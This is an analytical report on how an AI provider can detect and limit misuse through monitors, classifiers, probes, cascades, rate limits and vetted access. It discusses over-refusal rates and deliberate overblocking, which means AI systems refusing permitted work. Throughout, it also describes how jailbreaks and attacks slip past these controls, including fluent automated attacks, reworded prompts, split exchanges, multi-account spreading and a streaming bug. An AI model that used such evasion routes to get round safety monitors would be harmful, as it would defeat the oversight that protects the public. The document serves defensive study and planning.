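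The same investigation raises a problem for the rule. OpenAI suspended the accounts but reported none of the incidents to the authorities, according to The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes*. OpenAI says it informs the police when it sees an imminent and credible risk of harm, and US law doesn't generally require more, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI and Other AI Chatbots Answered Pathogen and Poison Queries*. A limit on open FBI investigations would never have been triggered, so the example provider should instead count the cases its own reviewers confirm.

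The developer also has to restrict the service or shut it down quickly enough. Clymer and colleagues allow one month for this. In their simulation, risk crosses the developer's limit three months after a universal jailbreak appears, because inexperienced attackers need a long time to do large-scale harm. The inputs are only examples, and a month would be too slow for a harm that takes days.

### Biological weapons and cybercrime

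Greenblatt and Shlegeris think a monitor for cybercrime can be less reliable than one for biological weapons. Thousands or tens of thousands of people already hack for pay, so a model that isn't vastly better than they are does harm mainly by making their work cheaper. They suggest that a company could keep damage below $100 million by keeping cybercrime queries below about 100,000, which works out at $1,000 of damage per query, whereas a few hundred queries about a biological weapon could be too many. For cybercrime, the aim is to limit the total damage, since one attacker who gets through does limited harm.

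If a company detects 5 per cent of cybercrime queries and bans an account at the first detection, each account gets 19 queries through on average. Attackers would need about 5,300 accounts to send 100,000 queries undetected. This would hinder them only if accounts were hard to get, and Greenblatt and Shlegeris accept that a company may be unable to check identities on its main API. In that case, they would have the company estimate the total number of cybercrime queries and the likely damage, and require identity checks once the damage reached some threshold.

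The provider makes this estimate by dividing the number of queries it has confirmed by the detection rate. Five confirmed queries a day at 5 per cent detection imply 100 a day, or 36,500 a year, which is well under 100,000. If the monitor catches only 1 per cent, the provider would still see five a day, but the true total would be 182,500 a year.

The figure of $1,000 per query may also be out of date. A query today could do more damage than one to GPT-4, because models can now find thousands of severe software vulnerabilities (Brown, Bhargav et al., *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, 2026).

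### Reading the flags

Greenblatt and Shlegeris assume that people can audit 0.1 per cent of the queries to the biology endpoint, which means a false positive rate of about 0.1 per cent if misuse is rare. The example provider has no such endpoint, so it would have to monitor all 10 million daily queries and would get about 10,000 false flags a day at the same rate. Reading them at 15 seconds each would take 42 hours a day, which would require just over five people working eight-hour shifts every day of the year. A reviewer can dismiss a question about sourdough in 15 seconds, but an expert might need much longer for a question about viruses. At two minutes per flag, the reviews would take 333 hours a day.

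Large developers have reached similar false positive rates. Anthropic's classifiers refused 0.05 per cent of harmless queries over a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to *Exstill* (2026), while an earlier version had raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points. For the example provider, these rates would mean 5,000 and 38,000 mistaken refusals a day. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), which describes the newer classifiers, gives refusal rates on real traffic from the first week after deployment. The example provider should also measure its own rate on real traffic, because a small test set can't distinguish 0.05 per cent from 0.4 per cent.

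Almost all the flags will be false. Of the 1,000 harmful queries a day assumed earlier, say 100 concern the kind of weapon this monitor looks for. The monitor flags five of them, so about one flag in 2,000 is real. In general, if a share π of queries is harmful, the monitor flags a share d of those, and f is the false positive rate, then the share of flags that are real is πd / (πd + (1 − π)f). Here π is one in 100,000, so even if the monitor caught every harmful query, only about one flag in 100 would be real.

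A reviewer who spends 15 seconds on each flag reads about 1,900 in a shift, sees roughly one real case, and could easily dismiss it with the rest. If reviewers recognise only half of the real flags, the effective detection rate falls to 2.5 per cent, and the chance of catching an attacker over 100 queries falls from 99.4 to 92 per cent. The d in the formula therefore has to be the detection rate after human review.

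Honest users are also more likely to be falsely flagged the more queries they send. Someone who sends 300 harmless queries in a month has a 26 per cent chance of getting at least one false flag. A provider that banned people after a single flag would soon lose a large share of its customers, and mistaken bans can be hard to undo. OpenAI blocks an end user's identifier only when it is highly confident of a violation, but says it can't currently unblock one.

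### Counting flags by account

Providers can make better use of the same flags by adding them up for each account. Clifford describes providers that label an account high-risk after repeated blocked requests, then warn the user, reduce their access or ban them.

Say the example provider's queries come from a million accounts that send ten each per day, and that ten of those accounts belong to attackers. Over ten days, every account sends 100 queries. A harmless account gets 0.1 flags on average and an attacker's account gets five. The provider can then choose how many flags an account needs before a person looks at it:

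| Flags needed for review | Attackers caught | Accounts to review in ten days | Share that are attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.4% | 95,000 | 1 in 9,600 |
| 2 | 96% | 4,600 | 1 in 480 |
| 3 | 88% | 160 | 1 in 18 |
| 7, with a looser monitor | over 99.9% | 80 | 1 in 8 |

With a threshold of one flag, the share is worse than one in 2,000 because an attacker's several flags now count as one account. Requiring three flags makes the review manageable but lets more attackers finish. The looser monitor in the bottom row avoids that trade-off. It flags 1 per cent of harmless queries and, by assumption, 20 per cent of harmful ones. Nobody could read its 100,000 flags a day, but software can count them, and attackers build up flags much faster than other users. The provider has to count them silently because blocking queries with a monitor this loose would infuriate customers.

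These numbers assume that false flags fall on harmless users at random, but in practice they fall on biologists. If 2,000 biologists used the service and the original monitor flagged 5 per cent of their queries, about 1,760 of them would reach three flags in ten days, which is more than the reviewers could handle. In *Censoring policies for Biology in the name of the 'Trusted Access'*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a diabetes researcher complains that GPT-6 Astra pauses on every turn and sometimes censors harmless requests. A few angry posts don't show how often this happens, but they suggest that false flags burden biologists. A separate tier for known researchers would remove many of these flags.

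Counting by account also fails if the attacker uses many accounts. Brown and colleagues found that a standard monitor caught hacking attempts spread across accounts only about 20 per cent of the time, at modest false positive rates. They built a monitor that groups similar activity from different accounts and passes the most suspicious groups to a language model. In simulated traffic with 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one, it caught 65.8 per cent of these attempts and the best standard monitor caught 55 per cent, with both flagging 1.47 per cent of harmless conversations. The advantage narrowed as harmless traffic grew, and the example provider has 100,000 harmless queries for each harmful one of this kind, so it may gain less.

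The grouping may be more useful against people who return after a ban. Six testers attacked Brown and colleagues' monitor for two months. It often recognised their repeated jailbreak attempts even after they switched accounts, because they reused variants of the same attack.

### Comparing harm avoided with cost

Clymer and colleagues estimate the harm a model adds in a year by multiplying the number of attempts, the damage from a successful attempt, and the increase in the chance of success compared with having no AI assistant. In their full model, the chance of success depends on how long attackers are willing to spend, and safeguards reduce it by using up their time. The example provider can start with a simpler estimate.

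If a model receives 100 harmful queries a day and each attempt to cause harm takes 100 queries, there are 365 attempts a year. Most would fail whatever the model answered. If the unprotected model raises each attempt's chance of success by one in 10,000 and a success does $1 billion of damage, the expected added harm is $36.5 million a year.

For the version of the monitor that sends every flag to a reviewer, the yearly costs might be:

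- **Review.** 42 hours a day at $40 an hour is about $0.6 million.
- **Computing.** Running the monitor costs $0.4 million, as a guess.
- **Harmless users.** If each flag blocks an answer, and a lost answer costs an honest user 50 cents, 3.65 million mistakes cost $1.8 million.

The total is $2.8 million. The benefit depends on which assumptions hold:

| Case | Attackers stopped | Harm avoided | Harm left | Yearly benefit needed to justify deployment |
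|---|---|---|---|---|
| All assumptions hold | 99.4% | $36.3m | $0.2m | $3.0m |
| 30% have an unseen method | 70% | $25.4m | $11.1m | $13.9m |
| Five answers are enough | 23% | $8.3m | $28.2m | $31.1m |
| Banned users return freely | about 0% | about $0 | $36.5m | $39.3m |

The last column adds the monitor's cost to the remaining harm. Deploying the model is better than withholding it only if the model's benefit exceeds this total. In the first three cases the monitor is clearly worth running, even when it stops fewer than a quarter of attackers. But the benefit needed to justify deployment is ten times as large in the third case as in the first. If attackers moved to other companies, the public gain would be smaller in every row.

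The one-in-10,000 figure is the least certain input, so a provider should try a range of values. At one in 100,000, the expected harm is $3.65 million, and a monitor that stops 70 per cent of attackers avoids $2.5 million of it, which is less than the monitor costs. If the provider counted flags by account instead of blocking individual answers, it would save nearly all of the review cost and the cost to harmless users. The monitor would then cost a little over $0.4 million and would again be worth running.

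## Choosing cheap filters and monitors

The $0.4 million a year for running the monitor is about a hundredth of a cent per query, but real monitors can cost far more or less. If the example provider spends an average of half a cent per query on computing, or about $18 million a year, a monitor that adds 23.7 per cent costs $4.3 million a year and one that adds 1 per cent costs $180,000. Anthropic described monitors with each of these overheads, about a year apart, and testers found the cheaper one harder to break.

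### Refusals, word lists and odd text

Developers do refusal training before a model goes on sale, so it adds nothing to the cost of a query. They train the model on harmful requests paired with refusals, and often reward it for answers that human or AI raters prefer. A provider can also put a safety reminder in the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede every conversation. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) describes a fixed reminder of this kind in the API. The reminder might add a few hundred tokens (the word fragments that models process) to each query, but because the text never changes, the provider can process it once and reuse most of the work.

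These measures mostly stop people who ask outright for harmful help. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) reports that the model complied with almost none of the harmful chat requests, and with at most 2 per cent when testers added a jailbreak. But it complied with 30 per cent of the harmful tasks in a test for agents, and prompt injections succeeded 33 per cent of the time. So the example provider can't assume that refusals that work in its chat app will also work in its agent product.

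Refusal training also does little against people who are trying hard to get around it. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) replayed a sample of prompts that testers had written to attack Claude. A model with no safety training gave harmful answers to only about 16 per cent of them, probably because the testers had altered many questions so much that the answers were harmless. Refusal training reduced this only to 14 per cent. Adding a classifier on prompts reduced it to 2 per cent, and adding another on answers reduced it to 0.5 per cent.

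A blocklist checks every prompt for listed words or phrases and costs almost nothing to run. It stops careless users and people who copy a known jailbreak word for word. Anyone who rewords the request gets past it, and it may also block harmless requests, such as those from a student writing about the history of poisons. *xAI's Grok 4 has no meaningful safety guardrails* (2025), a post by an outside tester, reported that simple keyword filters appeared within a week of Grok 4's release. They blocked some queries about chemistry, biology and self-harm but stopped none of the methods the tester had already described. This is one person's account, but it matches what one would expect of a blocklist.

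A topic filter uses a small trained model to decide what a prompt is about. The filters described in xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) reject requests on subjects such as biological and chemical weapons, self-harm and child sexual abuse material. xAI trains them on synthetic and real data, and uses Grok to apply various attacks. xAI says the filter on Grok 4.20 refuses almost all direct requests for restricted chemical and biological knowledge, but direct requests are the easiest to catch. The forum essay *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* criticised xAI for not explaining what its filters were or how well they worked.

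xAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) gives a result for attacks too: under a broad set of jailbreaks, the model complied with 0.73 per cent of the requests it should have refused. This is compatible with the cheap universal jailbreaks that FAR.AI found for the same model, because an average over many attacks stays low even if a few of them work nearly every time.

A topic filter can't distinguish a vaccine researcher from a poisoner, so it is better suited to selecting conversations for a closer check than to blocking them. *Constitutional Classifiers++* notes that OpenAI uses a fast model to pick out conversations about biology, then runs a classifier that needs more compute on only those.

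A filter for unusual text looks for prompts that don't resemble ordinary writing. A small language model estimates the probability pᵢ of each token given the tokens before it, and the filter calculates the perplexity of the n tokens, exp(−(1/n) Σ log pᵢ). If every token had a probability of one in 20, the perplexity would be 20. The apparent gibberish that some automated attacks add to a prompt can score in the thousands, but so can product codes, DNA sequences and text in a language the small model was barely trained on.

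An unusual-text filter gives ordinary scores to attacks written in fluent prose, and these attacks take little effort to produce. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) had a language model write some, with a single attempt at each. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to act as a monitor, missed 21 per cent of them. The example provider could use the filter to send encoded prompts for a further check, but shouldn't block prompts based on the filter alone.

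### Guard classifiers

A guard classifier costs more to run because a second language model has to process the conversation. Sharma and colleagues trained two from a "constitution", a written list of permitted content, such as explanations of high-school chemistry, and forbidden content, such as how to purify restricted chemicals. A model without safety training wrote prompts and answers for each entry. The team then translated and paraphrased these and added known jailbreaks to make more examples. One classifier judged the prompt. The other scored the answer token by token and cut it off when the score passed a threshold, so users didn't have to wait for a check of the whole answer.

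A small team can start by prompting a general model to do the same job, but the results will probably be worse. In Anthropic's tests, the trained classifiers stopped more attacks than prompted versions of a larger model and refused fewer harmless requests. Rewriting the prompt may not help much, since Kramár and colleagues tried eight alternatives to theirs and saw no significant improvement. Sharma and colleagues found that describing permitted content in the constitution was essential for limiting false refusals, so that half deserves as much care as the half on forbidden content.

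Their best-known results come from two systems. The first was a prototype that about 183 active testers spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying to jailbreak, for a reward of up to $15,000. No tester got it to answer all ten forbidden questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. But the prototype refused about 44 per cent of ordinary traffic, so no provider could have sold it.

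The second was a practical version for chemical weapons only. It cut the success rate of automated jailbreaks from 86 per cent to 4.4 per cent and added 23.7 per cent to computing costs. The 0.38-point rise in refusals mentioned earlier also came from this version, and was only about 19 of the 5,000 conversations in the sample. When the team applied the improved method to the prototype's wider constitution, which also covered biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the false positive rate was about 1.74 per cent, or about 174,000 wrong refusals a day for the example provider. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* later reported that a bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find flaws, had found one universal jailbreak.

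Testers also found a programming error that let users receive up to 128 more tokens of an answer after the classifier had flagged it. A small provider is at least as likely to make such a mistake, so it should test the whole product as well as the classifier.

Further testing showed that two separate classifiers could miss an exchange in which neither the prompt nor the answer looked harmful alone. Such attacks also made the model less useful to the attacker. Two reduced Claude Opus 4's accuracy on difficult science questions from 74 per cent to 32 and 49 per cent. Anthropic responded with an exchange classifier, which judges the answer together with the prompt but needed about 50 per cent more computing power than the two classifiers it replaced.

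### Probes

A probe needs less computation than a guard classifier because it reuses the main model's activations, the internal numbers the model already produces while processing each token. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability of harm, σ(w·x + b), where x is the activations, w the weights, b a constant and σ a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. *Constitutional Classifiers++* compares the two approaches for an open Google model with 27 billion parameters. A probe on all the model's layers needs about 377,000 calculations per token, while a separate model with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, or about 20,000 times as many.

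The example provider hosts its own model and can read these activations, but a company that builds on someone else's API usually can't. Training a probe also takes some expertise, and each probe works only on the model it was trained on, so the provider has to retrain it when that model changes.

Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested probes on prompts about hacking and ran into trouble with very long ones. A simple probe averages its scores over all the tokens, so one harmful sentence in a million tokens of code hardly changes the result. Training on long prompts fixed this but cost 22 times as much. The probe they selected instead takes a weighted average over each window of ten tokens, with more weight on the most relevant ones, and uses the highest average. Using the highest score can increase false alarms, because a longer prompt gives the probe more chances to raise one. One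 version that took the highest score flagged 82 per cent of harmless long prompts.

| Monitor | Harmless coding prompts flagged | Legitimate security questions flagged | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Fluent automated attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 0.3% | 14% | 9% | 6% | 21% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, prompted | 0.7% | 26% | 11% | 55% | 42% |
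| Simple linear probe | 1.05% | 11% | 14% | 99% | 48% |
| Selected probe | 0.7% | 7% | 9% | 3% | 42% |

The selected probe did nearly as well as Gemini 2.5 Flash, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost, on an error score that counts false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as missed attacks. This weighting is sensible when almost all traffic is harmless, but it can make a monitor that misses many attacks look good. The probe missed 42 per cent of the fluent attacks and 26 per cent of those that became harmful gradually over a conversation. With a false-alarm rate of 0.7 per cent, it would also wrongly flag about 70,000 of the example provider's queries a day. Google has put probes based on this work into Gemini, but a provider shouldn't rely on a probe like this alone to block queries.

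### Human review and signs of failure

Human review is the most expensive control. At $40 an hour, a 15-second review costs 17 cents, more than 30 times as much as generating the answer, and a two-minute review costs $1.33. But a reviewer can consider an account's whole history. The Frontier Model Forum notes that monitoring behaviour over time can reveal someone collecting information for a weapon even if no single prompt triggers a filter. Such monitoring is hard to do without invading privacy or flagging honest research. Review also usually comes too late to stop someone who needs only one answer.

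Since a control doesn't log the attacks it misses as attacks, the provider has to look for indirect signs of failure:

| Control | Signs of failure in the logs |
|---|---|
| Refusal training or system prompt | An account gets several refusals, then a long answer on the same subject |
| Blocklist or topic filter | A similar prompt gets through minutes after a blocked one |
| Unusual-text filter | Flags cluster in a few languages or file types, while confirmed misuse has ordinary scores |
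| Guard classifier | Confirmed misuse scores just below the threshold, or users receive text after a flag |
| Probe | The flag rate jumps after a model update or changes with prompt length |
| Human review | The queue gets longer, and reviewers spend less time on each case and confirm fewer |

To see most of these signs, the provider needs to keep scores for queries it didn't flag, along with the version of each control and the time the last token reached the user. A provider setting up a filter in a hurry can easily leave these out, and it can't recover them later.

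### Cascades

In a cascade, a cheap monitor checks every query and passes suspicious ones to an expensive monitor. Suppose the cheap monitor costs 1 unit per query and the expensive one costs 50. If the cheap monitor passes on 2 per cent of queries, the average cost is 1 + 0.02 × 50 = 2 units per query. That is twice the cost of using the cheap monitor alone, but 1/25 of the cost of running the expensive one on everything.

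The expensive monitor can't catch anything that the cheap one doesn't pass on. If the cheap monitor flags a share d₁ of attacks, and the expensive monitor catches a share d₂ of those, the cascade catches d₁ × d₂. This can never exceed d₁, however good the expensive monitor is. The detection rates below are made up for illustration:

| Setup | Attacks the cheap monitor flags | Cost per query | Attacks caught if the expensive monitor catches 95% |
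|---|---|---|---|
| Pass on 2% of traffic | 70% | 2 | 66.5% |
| Pass on 10% of traffic | 90% | 6 | 85.5% |
| Expensive monitor on everything | – | 50 | 95% |

With the cheap monitor on its strict setting, a perfect expensive monitor would raise the combined detection rate only from 66.5 to 70 per cent. Loosening the cheap monitor so that it flags more queries helps much more. The provider can do this because a flag at this stage only leads to another check, which users don't notice. False positive rates multiply in the same way. If the cheap monitor sends 2 per cent of harmless queries to the expensive one, which flags 2.5 per cent of those, the final false positive rate is 0.05 per cent. That would halve the 42 hours of daily review estimated earlier.

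Finding out what the cheap monitor misses is harder. Suppose it misses 300 of the 1,000 harmful queries a day, and the provider runs the expensive monitor on a random 0.1 per cent of the traffic it let through. The sample would contain a missed attack only about once every three days. Testing the cheap monitor on a set of known attacks is quicker. Anthropic set the threshold for its first stage so that it flagged the vast majority of examples from internal red-teaming.

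That two-stage cascade ran a small classifier on all traffic and a second classifier, which used about three times as much compute, on roughly 10 per cent of it. The small classifier accounts for 1/(1 + 0.1 × 3), or 77 per cent, of the total compute, so reducing the second classifier's compute would save little. Anthropic next replaced the small classifier with a probe, which passed on about 5.5 per cent of traffic to the second classifier. The system combines the two scores for that traffic because a probe and a classifier make less similar mistakes than two classifiers do.

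*Constitutional Classifiers++* compares the four designs. A "high-risk vulnerability" is an attack that gets answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, with each answer at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's.

| Design | Computing cost (2025 design = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers (2025 design) | 100 | 13 in 695,000 queries | 0.073% |
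| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two classifiers | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Cascade with a probe first | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The saving in computing is large and credible. Anthropic estimates that the last design needs about 1 per cent as much computing as Claude Opus 4. With the same classifier, that percentage would be higher for a smaller main model, so the example provider should calculate its own figure.

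The evidence on robustness is weaker than it looks in the table. Testers found vulnerabilities at a rate almost three quarters lower in the last design than in the first, but they found only 14 in the two designs together. If both designs were equally easy to break, testers would still find at most one of the 14 in the newer design about 15 per cent of the time by chance. Anthropic also changed the questions and rewards between rounds of testing. Participants in the bug bounty found no universal jailbreak for the two-classifier cascade, but experts outside the programme found some with automated tools and considerable effort.

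The drop in false refusals also depends on the baseline. Anthropic reports an 87 per cent reduction from the figure in the 2025 paper, but its later rebuild of the 2025 design had a refusal rate of only 0.073 per cent. Two of the other designs in the table had lower refusal rates than the final one.

Google DeepMind's cascade uses two thresholds. It accepts a prompt if the probe's score is low, flags it if the score is high, and sends the rest to Gemini 2.5 Flash. In one setting, it sent 8 per cent of prompts to Flash and made fewer errors, by the same weighted measure, than either the probe or Flash alone. Kramár and colleagues also report that a cascade can outperform Flash at roughly a fiftieth of its cost. Most of the error bars overlap, so the saving is better established than the gain in accuracy. If the probe gives an attack a low score, the cascade still accepts it without a second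 check.

The example provider could start with a prompted general model behind a topic filter, then replace the filter with a probe once it has trained one. Logging flags without blocking anything for the first few weeks would let it measure the false positive rate on real traffic before false positives affect users. Anthropic ran its final design in this logging-only mode for a month.

### Blocking too much on purpose

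A provider that can't build a more accurate classifier can make its existing one stricter by lowering the score at which it blocks a request. The classifier then catches more attacks but also blocks more requests from honest users. Anthropic calls the harmless and low-risk requests that it blocks for this reason a "safety margin", and made the margin larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models.

A provider can roughly calculate how low to set its blocking threshold. Let p be the probability that a request is harmful, H the harm from answering it if it is, and B the benefit of answering it if it isn't. Blocking the request avoids expected harm of pH and loses expected benefit of (1 − p)B, so it is worthwhile when p > B/(B + H). Under the earlier assumption that a harmful query does 5,000 times as much harm as an ordinary one does good, the provider should block any request with more than a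 1 in 5,001 chance of being harmful. Since 1 query in 10,000 is harmful on average, that threshold is about twice the average probability.

That conclusion is too strict if blocked attackers succeed anyway. If 90 per cent of them rephrase the request successfully or get the same help elsewhere, blocking prevents only a tenth of the harm, and the threshold rises to one in 501. The provider also has to check how often requests with a given classifier score turn out to be harmful before treating that score as a probability, which takes many reviewed examples.

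The number of harmless requests that a low threshold blocks depends on how many honest people ask about the subject. Suppose biology makes up 0.5 per cent of the example provider's traffic and coding 40 per cent, and a low threshold blocks one in ten harmless requests in either subject. The provider would then wrongly refuse 5,000 biology requests and 400,000 coding requests a day. The biology refusals are only 0.05 per cent of all traffic, which seems low, but a biologist who asks 20 questions a day would get about two refusals.

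A low threshold therefore suits the provider's filter for biological and chemical weapons, where a single successful misuse could be terrible and most customers never ask anything similar. It may also be reasonable for a few days after someone publishes a new jailbreak, while staff retrain the classifier. It works poorly for coding, particularly in the API and the agent product, where one wrong refusal can stop an automated job that nobody is watching.

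### Handing requests to a weaker model

The provider can pass a flagged request to an older or smaller model that lacks the dangerous skill, instead of refusing it. An honest user still gets an answer, though a worse one, and an attacker gets less help. The weaker model usually costs less per query, but the provider has to keep it running and maintain its safeguards. An old model that is easier to jailbreak could give an attacker a way around the newer model's protection.

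To compare the options, suppose that an honest answer from the main model is worth 1 unit and a harmful one does 5,000 units of harm. Assume that the weaker model gives half the benefit and a tenth of the harm. The expected net benefit of each choice is then:

| Chance that the request is harmful | Main model answers | Weaker model answers | Refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20,000 | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0 |
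| 1 in 2,000 | −1.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 1 in 500 | −9 | −0.5 | 0 |

The weaker model is the best choice for moderately suspicious requests, which a provider would otherwise answer in full or refuse. The provider would still refuse the most suspicious ones. The advantage depends on the weaker model being less dangerous, which may be true for finding new software vulnerabilities. It is unlikely to be true for writing phishing emails, since an old model can already do that well.

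The provider should tell users when it switches models. Otherwise, someone checking code for security flaws could take a weaker model's failure to find any as a sign that the code is secure. xAI promises never to downgrade Grok 4.5 silently or fall back to another model, presumably because customers dislike such changes. The Frontier Model Forum describes an experimental control that deliberately slows or worsens answers without telling a suspected attacker, and warns that it could severely mislead a legitimate user. However, a visible switch tells an attacker which prompts triggered the classifier. The provider can limit what an attacker learns this way by counting switches per account and reviewing accounts that trigger many.

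For the example provider, falling back to a weaker model suits security and coding questions in the chat app. Refusing at a low threshold would block too many honest users there, and a person can see the notice and decide whether to rely on the answer. API customers need a field in the response that names the model, since their software may depend on its abilities. In the agent product, a switch halfway through a task could leave a weaker model to finish changes that are too complex for it. Pausing the task and asking the customer how to proceed is safer, unless the provider suspects the customer of misuse.

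## Restricting accounts, tools and data transfers

Restrictions on accounts, tools and data transfers can block or limit an attack that filters, classifiers and human reviewers fail to recognise. If the accountant's agent has no tool for sending email, hidden instructions can't make it forward her invoices, however well they are disguised. If a server can send out only 20 gigabytes a day, a thief who controls it can't take more than that each day. A new jailbreak can quickly make a classifier much less useful, but it doesn't change these restrictions, so a small safety staff doesn't have to retrain anything to keep up.

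Restrictions also take abilities away from honest users. A classifier with a false positive rate of 0.05 per cent wrongly flags one in 2,000 of their queries, whereas removing an agent's access to email affects every customer who bought it to answer email. Restrictions therefore suit abilities that few honest users need, or that the provider can restore to those who do.

### Limits on users

Most limits on users apply to an account, so users can get around them by opening another one. Identity checks make this harder. Confirming an email address adds almost no difficulty, and requiring a payment card adds more. Requiring a passport with a live selfie adds the most, but it also drives away customers who value their privacy or have no passport. Even a perfect check only identifies the user, which is little help in judging what they intend.

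A rate limit caps the number of queries or actions an account can make in a given time. It mainly hinders harms that need volume, such as distillation or mass phishing, and does little against someone who needs only 100 answers, because honest customers sometimes ask that many questions in a day. Suppose the example provider limits each chat account to 200 queries a day. Someone who wanted 10 million answers to train a copy would need 50,000 account-days, for example 500 accounts for 100 days. If one in 1,000 of the provider's million accounts had an honest reason to exceed the limit, the limit would inconvenience 1,000 customers. The provider could raise it for those who pass an identity check. The provider should count queries per customer rather than per API key, since one customer can create many keys.

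Rate limits also give reviewers time to act. In the earlier example, the monitor stopped only 64 per cent of attackers who could send 80 of their 100 queries while a flag awaited review. Allowing only 20 queries on sensitive subjects during the wait would raise this to 98 per cent. But this limit depends partly on recognising those subjects, so the provider needs a topic filter.

Bans work best when accounts are hard to replace. The provider can ban the payment card, the device or the whole organisation along with the account. Wider bans are harder to evade but affect more innocent people, such as a reseller's other customers. A contract that requires resellers to pass on a stable identifier for each end user would let the provider ban one person instead of the whole reseller. Since some bans will be mistakes, a cautious provider pauses an account after several flags and bans it permanently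 only after someone has read the flags.

A regional block is quick to set up, because the provider can use the location of the connection or the country of the payment card. It is also easy to get around, as the trade in Claude accounts in China suggests. Providers sometimes exclude regions for practical reasons. OpenAI doesn't offer its programme for security professionals in some regions because, it says, it can't approve accounts there under its current identity-verification requirements.

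Blocks by nationality are harder to apply precisely. In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop every foreign national from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those in the United States and on Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic switched off both models for all customers to be sure of complying, presumably because it had no quick way to sort its users by nationality. Other providers that know little about their users may also have to block everyone to comply with such an order.

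### Releasing a model in stages

Staged release means giving a model to a few users first and adding more over time. Anthropic did this with its Mythos models, which are unusually good at finding software vulnerabilities. In April 2026, it gave Mythos Preview to a small group of organisations in a programme called Project Glasswing. The aim was to help them prepare their defences, Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic is giving companies, including Amazon, Apple, and Microsoft, access*. The programme began with about 50 participants, and Anthropic added 150 more in June, including power, water and healthcare companies, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026). A week later, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public.

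The delay gives defenders time to find and fix vulnerabilities before attackers have a similar model. Each new participant broadens the defence but also adds another way for access to leak. If each organisation had an independent 0.1 per cent chance per month of losing control of its access, the chance of at least one leak in any month would be about 5 per cent with 50 participants and 18 per cent with 200. The delay is also less useful if a competitor releases an equally capable model during it.

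A provider can also widen access to a model's results while keeping the model restricted. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the riskiest behaviour occurs when users have direct access and can try to steer the model. In August, Anthropic therefore let business customers run Mythos 5 inside a scanning product. The customer selects code, and the product returns a list of vulnerabilities with severity ratings and suggested fixes. A person has to approve each fix, and the customer can't ask Mythos to write an exploit. A list of flaws in a widely used program would still help an attacker as well as its maintainers, so it matters that Anthropic restricts the scans to code the customer owns.

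The example provider could copy this cheaply. A product that accepts a document and returns a summary in a fixed format is much harder for an attacker to misuse than an open chat box, but far fewer customers would find it useful.

### Vetted access

In security work, a provider might want different limits for different people because the same request can come from a defender or an attacker. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks the model to find vulnerabilities in "my code". The user may want to patch the code or break into a system that runs it.

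Vetting users can change whether a provider should answer a request. If one in 1,000 requests to write an exploit is harmful, the provider should refuse them all, because that share is above the earlier blocking threshold of 1 in 5,001. Suppose the provider vets applicants, and this excludes 95 per cent of the harmful requests and 20 per cent of the honest ones. The harmful share of the remaining requests is 0.00005 / (0.00005 + 0.7992), or about 1 in 16,000, which is below the threshold, so the provider should answer them. But an attacker who passes the vetting will have every request answered, so the provider also has to monitor the users it admits.

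OpenAI began its programme in February 2026. In April, OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) announced an expansion to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. It also announced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model with fewer restrictions that can help analyse a compiled program for malware without the source code. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) described the change as a move away from restricting what models do and towards checking who uses them. OpenAI now calls the programme Daybreak. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes a similar programme, which Anthropic divided into three tiers in October 2026.

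| Tier | Who may join | What it unlocks | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Malware analysis, incident response, checking whether a vulnerability is real | Identity or business check, multi-factor login, short-lived API keys |
| Anthropic Red Team Access | Organisations, up to 75 users each | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits | Evidence of professional testing, background checks, company-controlled devices |
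| Anthropic Specialized Access | Organisations, up to 25 users each | Authorised tests of critical systems such as power grids | In-depth review with the US government |
| OpenAI Daybreak Blue | Individuals, companies and governments | Fewer refusals on some models for defensive work | OpenAI's review; for individuals, an identity check and a hardware security key |
| OpenAI Daybreak Red | Approved organisations | Fewer refusals on newer models, and access to specialised cyber models | Review of the organisation; separate approval for GPT-6 Cyber |

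Neither company removes all its safeguards. Anthropic still prohibits extortion, denial-of-service attacks and mass destruction of data in every tier, and its biology safeguards stay on. With Daybreak Blue, OpenAI's newest models, such as GPT-6.2 Astra, keep their standard safeguards. OpenAI also leaves the reduced refusals off by default, so an administrator has to enable them for particular staff or projects. Someone who steals an ordinary employee's account at an approved company may therefore still face the standard refusals.

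The oversight that replaces the blocks is mostly keeping records and reading them. Anthropic requires most participants to let it retain their data, and by default it requires human review of automated flags. It restricts the programme on Amazon's Bedrock cloud service because Bedrock doesn't yet support that review. It makes an exception for some organisations that already have a data-retention exemption and use the models internally, so more of the protection has to come from vetting them. OpenAI's approval doesn't include zero data retention, an arrangement under which it stores no prompts or answers. In April, OpenAI warned that customers who wanted such arrangements might face limits, especially if they used its models through other companies' platforms.

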